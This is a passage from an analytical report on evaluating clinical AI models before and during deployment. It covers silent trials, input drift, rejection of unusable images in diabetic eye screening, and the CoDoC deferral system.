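Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial at the same Toronto hospital with a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. The swelling goes away without treatment in many infants, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have an invasive test with a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The model was meant to identify from an ultrasound which children would need surgery, so that others could avoid the invasive test.

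On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. It correctly identified 92% of obstructed kidneys and 69% of unobstructed ones. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for children at the clinic without the clinical team seeing the predictions. During this period, the model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold it classified every kidney as obstructed.

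The researchers counted 523 kidneys in the trial, but this number includes repeat scans of the same kidneys in 150 patients. Kwong and colleagues treated the scans as independent, so their margins of error are too narrow. A drop from 0.90 to 0.50 is far too large for wider margins to cast doubt on it.

The researchers suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. They first added age and side to the model as inputs, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then found that the original images were JPEGs, a format that alters pixel values to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which preserve pixel values exactly. Running the new images through the original processing steps had not removed this difference. When the researchers also saved the processed images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the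 AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side.

The threshold still needed adjusting, because the repaired model caught 98% of obstructed kidneys but would have raised false alarms for about 263 of the 387 unobstructed ones (68%). The 0.85 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers tried several repairs on the same data and kept the one that worked.

They therefore retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without them. This is good evidence that the final model worked on new patients at that hospital, but it does not show how much the retraining helped, because the patients had changed too. Some of the subgroup results are based on very few scans. For example, the model caught 100% of obstructions in children with swelling in both kidneys, but there was only one such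 scan.

### What the unlabeled scans could have revealed

Kwong and colleagues published enough detail to show what the hospital could have learned from the model's inputs and outputs alone and what it needed labels to learn.

| Measure | Original data → first silent trial | Visible without labels? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 61 → 35 weeks | Yes | Adding age and side barely helped |
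| Scans from Philips machines | 60% → 23% | Yes | Not tested separately |
| File format | JPEG → PNG | Yes | Converting the files restored most of the AUROC |
| Right side, among obstructed kidneys | 36% → 42% | No | Adding age and side barely helped |
| Share of scans showing an obstructed kidney | 11% → 26% | No | Not tested separately |
| Share of scans the model flagged | About 38% → 100% | Yes | A symptom of the failure |

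From the inputs alone, the hospital could have identified several possible causes of the model's poor performance, but not which were responsible. The change in scanners looks at least as serious as the change in age, but the model ranked patients well once the format was corrected, even with the new mix of scanners. The hospital could not have detected the change in side without labels, because the right kidney appeared in about half of all scans in both periods.

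The stored outputs would have been more useful, because staff could have noticed within days that a model that used to flag 38% of scans was now flagging all of them, and so had clearly gone wrong. Label shift could not explain the change, because the formula for estimating prevalence from the flagged share gives (1.00 − 0.31) / (0.92 − 0.31), which would require 113% of the kidneys to be obstructed.

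The hospital needed labels to measure the loss and confirm the repair. After the conversion to JPEG, the share of flagged scans fell from 100% to about 76%. Without labels, the hospital would have known that the format affected the model, but it could not have told the repaired model from one that flagged a random 76% of scans.

The label in this trial was whether the child had surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this depends partly on the family's wishes, the surgeon's judgment and the guidelines of the time. Some children whose scans counted as unobstructed may also have needed surgery later.

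The trial compared two periods at one hospital, so it is only indirect evidence about moving a model between hospitals. At another hospital, surgeons might operate on milder cases, and converting files would not correct for that difference.

This case also shows why repairing a fault can be better than rejecting the inputs. A good check for unfamiliar inputs might have rejected every PNG, as in the earlier example of a scanner that leaves a faint mark on every image. The children would have safely received their usual care, but the hospital would have given up a model that needed only one extra processing step. When a rule suddenly rejects nearly every patient, staff should look for a technical fault before concluding that the patients are different.

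### Larger and longer trials

Most models do not fail so completely. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay in hospital for more than three days. They ran it silently on all 1,052 admissions to the heart services at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London over six months in 2024. This outcome suits a silent trial because it is known by the fourth day and takes no extra work to label.

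The model's accuracy was 88% on stored records and about 78% in the silent trial. Rigny and colleagues call the results consistent, but the error rate nearly doubled. A change in the mix of patients explains little of the increase. Long stays made up 73% of the stored test set and, judging from the published figures, about 63% of the silent trial. If the model had stayed as accurate on both short and long stays, the new mix would have lowered its overall accuracy only to about 87%.

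Timing may be part of the reason. The researchers trained the model on data from the whole first day in the hospital and assumed diagnosis codes were already available then. In the silent trial, the model made its prediction at admission, when some of that information may have been missing. Rigny and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) ran a model at the University Hospital of Zurich for 13 months to predict which patients would miss an MRI appointment. The AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, and the researchers attribute part of the drop to changes in the inputs. A missing reason for the appointment had been one of the model's strongest signs of a no-show, but missing reasons became much rarer over the years.

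A silent trial can also be useful without individual labels. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on 13,802 chest X-rays at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and the trusts had to choose which ones would move an X-ray to the front of the queue. One option would have prioritized 11% of X-rays and another 38%. The trusts settled on one that would prioritize 22%.

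They did not check who in this group had lung cancer, and assumed that 1% did. The assumption has little effect on the false-alarm rate, because when 99% of patients do not have the disease, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and the share of X-rays flagged almost determines the specificity. The specificity was 79% for the final choice, and varying the assumed cancer rate from 0.5% to 2% changed it by about one percentage point. The flags could not show how many cancers the software would miss, so Bramley and colleagues also ran it on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed cancer, and it flagged 96% of them. They included only patients whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality, so the 96% does not measure how well the software detects cancers that the first reader overlooked.

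| Silent trial | Length | Size | Stored records → silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwong and colleagues, kidney obstruction | 5 months | 523 scans | AUROC 0.90 → 0.50 |
| Rigny and colleagues, length of stay | 6 months | 1,052 admissions | Accuracy 88% → 78% |
| McMahon and colleagues, missed appointments | 13 months | 5,882 appointments | AUROC 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Bramley and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2 months | 13,802 X-rays | No individual labels |

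Performance fell in all three trials that measured it. It also fell in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, which tested a system that looked for side effects of cancer treatment in 884 clinical notes over three months in 2025. The researchers expected the drop and attributed it to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases. B should therefore expect a model to be less accurate on live patients than on stored records, even at the hospital that supplied those records.

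### What trials measure and leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) searched three databases for trials published from 2015 to 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met its criteria. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC and the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in that clinic, and these checks varied widely in thoroughness, which makes the technical measures harder to trust.

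The review also found relatively little on how staff would use the software or what patients thought of it. The Toronto trial was more thorough. Kwong and colleagues timed the software, which took less than a minute per prediction, and surveyed 44 families. About two-thirds supported the use of AI in their child's care, and some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor.

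The review's abstract does not list input shifts or rejection rates among what trials reported. How often trials record either is an open question that is important for a hospital like B. Both are easy to record because they need no labels.

No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, but Project CANAIRI, an international group of researchers, is trying to write some. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduced the project and argued that hospitals can use silent trials to choose alert thresholds, check that data stay secure and compare results across groups of local patients, as well as to measure accuracy. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden, who leads the project, says that silent trials should become mandatory. She also worked on the review and on the Toronto trial, so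 these are not independent endorsements. The case for a requirement would be stronger if someone had compared hospitals that ran silent trials with hospitals that did not.

### Predictions that nobody acts on

A silent trial does not show whether acting on the model's output would help anyone. After the silent trial at the Zurich hospital, McMahon and colleagues randomly assigned high-risk patients to a reminder call or no call. The no-show rate was 21.9% among patients assigned a call and 22.0% among the rest. Staff reached only 158 of the 274 patients they called. Patients who answered missed fewer appointments than those who did not, but they may have been more likely to attend anyway.

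The silent trial had correctly indicated that the model could identify patients at somewhat higher risk, but it could not have shown in advance that calling them would make no overall difference.

### How the baseline ages

A silent trial also shows only what the hospital was like at the time. In Zurich, prostate scans made up 2–3% of appointments in the training data, 5% during the silent trial and nearly 10% by the end of the reminder study nine months later. By then, a rejection rule based on the training data might have referred twice as many of these patients as the silent trial suggested.

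Such changes do not always make a model less accurate. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on records from later years, up to 2021. None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC from year to year, but at one hospital the number of alerts rose for all three conditions.

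| Sepsis model | First test year | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Community hospital: patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.66% |
| Community hospital: patients with an alert | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Community hospital: AUROC | 0.963 | 0.956 |
| Heart and diabetes center: patients with sepsis | 3.70% | 3.89% |
| Heart and diabetes center: patients with an alert | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Heart and diabetes center: AUROC | 0.974 | 0.984 |

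If the community hospital had run a silent trial in 2018, it would have planned for about 1,190 sepsis alerts per 10,000 patients. By 2021 it would have had about 1,720, although sepsis had not become more common. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the likely cause is that staff recorded more observations per patient. But records also grew at the other hospital, where alerts stayed level, so B could not have predicted the increase from the longer records alone.

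This study only partly supports the idea that a baseline ages. The models ranked patients as well as before, and an analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones found no significant loss of benefit. The researchers also used stored records and judged each model at the end of the hospital stay, when it had the most information. Alert counts can change much faster in a crisis. The researchers cite a hospital that switched off its sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic after alerts more than doubled.

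B can keep its baseline current by continuing to compare inputs after the trial ends. At the Toronto children's hospital, Yan and colleagues measure every night how far the past month's inputs and predictions have moved from the data used to develop the model. They also track missing and out-of-range values. Using a fixed reference point makes gradual changes easier to detect. If B compared each month only with the one before, a rise in prostate scans from 5% to 10% over nine months would appear as monthly changes of about half a percentage point, each too small to raise an alarm.

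## Rejection in clinical use

In a silent trial, nobody acts on a rejection, but once a model is in use, staff have to decide what happens to the patient, who may have to wait or travel. Some of the clearest evidence comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy. A nurse photographs the back of the eye, and software looks for signs of disease. If the photograph is too poor, the software rejects it as "ungradable".

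### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's screening software (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Nurses in Thailand normally sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere, and a reply could take 10 weeks. The software could return a result in less than 10 minutes. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

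Working conditions explain many of the rejections. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some images were blurred or had dark areas. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that such flaws can hide parts of the eye that the software needs to analyze. Lighting also varied between clinics, so the same threshold could reject many more images at one clinic than at another.

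Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Under the old process, the nurse would have sent the photograph and the patient could have gone home, so a rejection could be more trouble for a patient than having no software.

In response, the research team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients traveled only if the specialist thought it necessary. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but does not say how many trips it saved.

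Rejections also took up the nurses' time. They were frustrated when the software rejected a photograph they believed showed no disease, and they sometimes tried to retake or edit it. Repeated attempts can weaken a quality check. Suppose the software wrongly accepts 10% of unusable photographs. If a nurse takes three unusable photographs of the same eye and the software's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Retaking the photograph is safer if the nurse first corrects the cause of the rejection, such as poor lighting.

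The software also let nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. But several clinics had slow internet connections, which delayed patients even when their photographs were good. One nurse said her clinic could screen only 10 patients in two hours.

A high rejection rate would be hard to sustain across Thailand. The country has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and it aims to screen 60% of these patients each year. If a fifth of those screened needed an appointment because of a poor image, there would be 540,000 extra appointments a year, or 2,700 for each specialist. Other eye doctors could take some of them, but patients with signs of disease would need appointments as well.

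*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a larger Thai study that ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral for diabetic eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The total combines these reasons, so it gives only an upper limit on referrals for ungradable images. Regional retina specialists also read every image to protect patients from the software's mistakes, so the software did not reduce the specialists' reading during the study.

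### Comparing rejection rates

The FDA authorized IDx-DR, another retinopathy system, based on a trial in 900 primary care patients. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives its sensitivity as 87.2% and its specificity as 90.7%. The system could assess 96.1% of patients, so it rejected about 4%.

The Thai figure of more than a fifth is a share of images, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If a patient needs two usable images and each has an independent 20% chance of rejection, 36% of patients will have at least one image rejected. If staff can retake images, the share of patients who get no result could be well below 20%.

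People and software can also differ on whether an image is usable. In suburban Myanmar, software used with a portable camera classed 52 of 414 eyes as ungradable, compared with 39 under the benchmark screening method. At least 13 of the eyes the software rejected were therefore gradable by the benchmark method.

To see how a higher rejection rate affects a clinic, suppose the clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that needs referral. Assume that the software has IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity for the patients it assesses, and that the clinic refers every patient the software rejects. Assume also that rejected patients are as likely as anyone else to have the disease.

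| Patients rejected | Total referrals | Patients with disease found if everyone attends | Found if a third of rejected patients never attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 204 | 88 | 86 |
| 20% | 337 | 90 | 83 |

If everyone attends, the higher rejection rate adds 133 referrals and finds two more patients with disease. If a third of the rejected patients never see a specialist, it finds three fewer. The software's accuracy on the images it accepts is the same in both rows, so a study reporting only that accuracy would not show the difference. Referral would find more disease if damaged eyes were harder to photograph, which is plausible.

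### Poor images and unfamiliar patients

A quality check looks for blur, darkness and similar faults. The developers of one system sorted example images by hand into adequate and inadequate quality, and found that some did not clearly belong in either group. A medical practice in Western Australia used this system for six months. Such a check depends on what people consider a usable image and does not measure whether the patient resembles those in the training data.

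A quality check can therefore pass a clear photograph of an eye with a disease that was absent from the training data and reject a blurred photograph of an ordinary eye.

| Patient at hospital B | Quality check | Check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image, familiar kind of patient | Accepts | Accepts |
| Blurred image, familiar kind of patient | Rejects | May reject, if the training images were clear |
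| Clear image, condition absent from A's records | Accepts | Should reject |
| Clear and familiar image that means something different at B | Accepts | Accepts |

The rejections in the Thai clinics were for poor image quality. They are good evidence of what happens to patients and staff after a rejection, but they do not show that software in clinical use can recognize unfamiliar patients.

Manufacturers also limit a product's scope in writing. The FDA summary for EyeArt, another retinopathy system, specifies two Canon camera models, a 45-degree field of view, a resolution of at least 1.69 megapixels and two photographs of each eye (copy hosted by Innolitics). These limits reduce differences in equipment between hospitals, but photographs of an unfamiliar eye disease can still meet all of them. A hospital with a different camera would also be using the product outside its stated scope, even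 if every image was sharp.

It is unclear whether any cleared device also rejects patients because they are unlike its training data. In 2021, Kompa and colleagues found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain when uncertain. Those were research models, so later commercial products may differ.

Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial that came closer to checking scope automatically. The software ran on mammograms from 12 screening sites in London without affecting care. Researchers tested automated eligibility checks and monitored the data for distribution shift. An eligibility check can exclude patients only for reasons that someone anticipated and wrote into it.

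The London researchers also monitored recall rates (the share of women called back for more tests) and adjusted the software's threshold during the study. A site doesn't need to know who has cancer to track how many women the software would recall. However, if cancer is more common at one site, lowering its recall rate to match the others could cause the software to miss cases.

### Learning when to defer to clinicians

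Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system for medical images that takes the clinicians' accuracy into account. It uses past cases to learn when to accept a diagnostic model's answer and when to reject it and defer to clinicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC works as follows:

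1. Collect tuning cases, each with the model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. Estimate how the model and the clinicians perform at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease.
3. Choose how much weight to give to catching disease and how much to avoiding false alarms.
4. Defer at scores where the clinicians do better by this measure, and use the model's answer at the others.

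Suppose that on tuning cases scored from 0.4 to 0.5, the model is right 75% of the time and clinicians 90%. If missed disease and false alarms count equally, CoDoC would defer new cases with those scores to clinicians. If the model is right 98% of the time for scores above 0.9 and clinicians 95%, CoDoC would use the model's answer for new cases in that range.

These estimates can be very noisy when there are few cases of disease, so CoDoC smooths them by letting each tuning case also influence the estimates for nearby scores. This worked about as well as searching directly for the best thresholds on large tuning sets, and better on a small one. CoDoC needs only the diagnostic model's score, so a hospital could add it to a purchased model without changing it.

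The researchers tested CoDoC on stored mammograms and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis (TB) screening. Each pair of percentages in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians | Model alone | Human reads per case, clinicians → CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 64.4%, 96.5% | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 1 → 0.15 |
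| New York mammograms, deferring to one reader | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 1 → 0.47 |
| TB X-rays in Bangladesh, one of five products | 89.2%, 67.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 1 → 0.26 |

In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may decide the result. When CoDoC deferred to this process, it cut the number of human reads by two-thirds and caught about as many cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth.

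The researchers also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading. The table does not clearly support this, because sensitivity was 64.4% with CoDoC and 67.6% with double reading. Among the 414 women with cancer in the test set, CoDoC would have missed about 13 more cancers. But about 100 fewer of the 25,442 women without cancer would have had a false alarm, and readers would have had far less work. A screening program might reasonably decide that these benefits do not justify the additional missed cancers.

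The New York result also needs caution, because only about 30 of the 7,074 breast exams in the test showed cancer. One more missed cancer would lower the sensitivity by about three percentage points. The specificity is much more certain, because nearly all the exams were from women without cancer.

### Taking CoDoC to a new site

In one test, which closely resembles hospital B's situation, the researchers applied the model behind the UK results at a U.S. community screening center whose patients it had not been trained on. The model did worse there, but CoDoC improved on both the model and the center's readers. CoDoC could raise sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points over the readers without a meaningful loss of specificity, or reduce the number of women called back from 127 to 96 per 1,000 while finding as many cancers. Either way, it cut human reading by about half.

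The gain in sensitivity is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points. It also depended on local labels for 8,783 tuning cases from the center, including 139 cancers. The researchers used half of these cases to train CoDoC and the other half to choose between versions.

Dvijotham and colleagues say that CoDoC improved on both the model and the clinicians even when they tuned it on only 40 cases from the new site. They probably mean 40 cancers, since 40 randomly chosen cases would contain no cancer about half the time. At the center's cancer rate, it would take about 2,500 cases to find 40 cancers, and each case would need a reader's decision and a confirmed diagnosis. A screening center may already have these cases in its archive, but a hospital that had to start collecting them could wait years. The UK researchers followed women for 39 months to establish who had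 cancer.

Unlabeled records alone cannot train CoDoC, because they do not show whether the model or the clinician was right. With labels, CoDoC can learn to defer at scores where the model does badly at B, even if the cause is concept shift. But its only input is the score, so it must treat familiar and unfamiliar patients the same way if they have the same score.

The score can still carry information about a group. In the UK test, CoDoC had no access to the women's ages, yet it deferred more often for those over 70, for whom the model raised more false alarms than the reader did. These deferrals recovered much of the lost accuracy for this group, but CoDoC still did not outperform the reader. They also meant more referrals for older women, so a program would need to check for the uneven rejection described earlier.

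### Whether reviewers do better on rejected cases

In the TB test, deferral helped with three of the five commercial products. The other two were already much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a better deferral rule could help with these two, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten ranges of scores for deferral and trained it on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC barely improved on either product used alone. For those products, the confidence score did not identify cases where the radiologists did better.

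A program that used only the software's answer could still miss other diseases that a radiologist might notice on the same chest X-ray, because the software looks only for TB. The test's accuracy figures leave out such findings, so they may undervalue referral.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on the assumption that clinicians would make the same decisions on deferred cases as they had originally. In practice, a reader would receive mostly cases that were difficult for the model, and might know that the model had declined them. Either could change how the reader works. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical, and Dvijotham and colleagues say that measuring the effect on clinicians will require studies of readers using the system live.

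Telling clinicians that a model has abstained is likely to affect their performance. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians did worse when told this than when they had no AI.

Reviewers can also be wrong when the software has given an answer, by overruling a correct warning. General practitioners using a retinopathy system called NaIA-RD agreed with at least 94.6% of its proposals not to refer a patient, but with only 23% to 87% of its proposals to refer one. An ophthalmologist checked a sample of the referral proposals that the doctors had overruled and found that 93% of the patients did need referral. The doctors were disagreeing with an answer, so these results do not show how they would handle a rejection.

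Hospital B could measure its reviewers' performance by mixing accepted and rejected cases in one list without marking which is which. If reviewers made more mistakes on the rejected cases, those cases would be harder for people too. B could then tell reviewers about the rejection for a random half of the cases to see whether the notice changed their decisions. Both checks would require confirmed diagnoses, and urgent cases would have to go straight to a clinician.

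### The work that rejections create

The rejection rate has to be low enough for the available staff to review the rejected cases. Suppose a clinic screens 60 patients a day and its specialist can review 10 rejected cases a day. At a rejection rate of 4%, the specialist receives two or three cases a day. At 20%, the specialist receives 12, so the backlog grows by two a day. After 50 working days, 100 patients are waiting, and the specialist would need 10 days to review them even if no new cases arrived.

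The clinic could lower the quality threshold to reject fewer images, but the software would then give results for some patients whose images are hard to read. MIT Technology Review's article suggests training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and improving the model's handling of imperfect images. Better lighting might reduce rejections without either change. The clinic should measure errors on the newly accepted images before counting the lower rejection rate as an improvement.

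CoDoC can also include a penalty for each deferral, so a hospital can trade some accuracy for less work. Whether CoDoC saves work depends on what the hospital did before. In the New York test, it cut human reading by more than half compared with having a radiologist read every mammogram, but added almost one human read for every two cases compared with using the model alone.

Poursoltan and colleagues recommend measuring how often the system passes cases to people, how long the follow-up takes, and whether cases that needed human review are missed or delayed. When software acts before anyone checks its output, a hospital also needs to know whether staff find mistakes in time to correct them. Counting referrals is not enough to establish that the process is safe, because a referral that reaches a doctor two weeks after a sepsis prediction would count as completed but could not help the patient.

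The Thai clinics would need more data, such as how many patients with rejected scans attended the specialist visit, how far they traveled and how many had eye disease. The clinics could then compare the specialists' findings with the nurses' belief that many of the rejected scans were normal. If the nurses were usually right, the clinics could give them more say in borderline cases.

### Prospective evidence

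Trials that follow patients after a rejection are probably rare, because few authorized devices have prospective trials of any kind. In an analysis published in *PLOS Digital Health* and reported by HealthDay (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of each of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the FDA up to December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Share of the 1,357 devices |
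|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 2.5% (about 34) |
| Posted trial results | 0.9% (12) |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 0.2% (3) |

The search could have missed trials registered elsewhere or published under another product name. Manufacturers may also have submitted unpublished test results to the FDA. The figures therefore do not rule out tests of the other devices, but a hospital can use only the results available to it.

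Even a good prospective trial may not measure what happens after a rejection. The IDx-DR trial measured how well the system detected retinopathy and how many patients it could assess. To learn whether rejection protects patients' sight, researchers would have to follow the 4% of patients who got no result, including those who never saw a specialist, and compare their outcomes with those of similar patients screened without the software.
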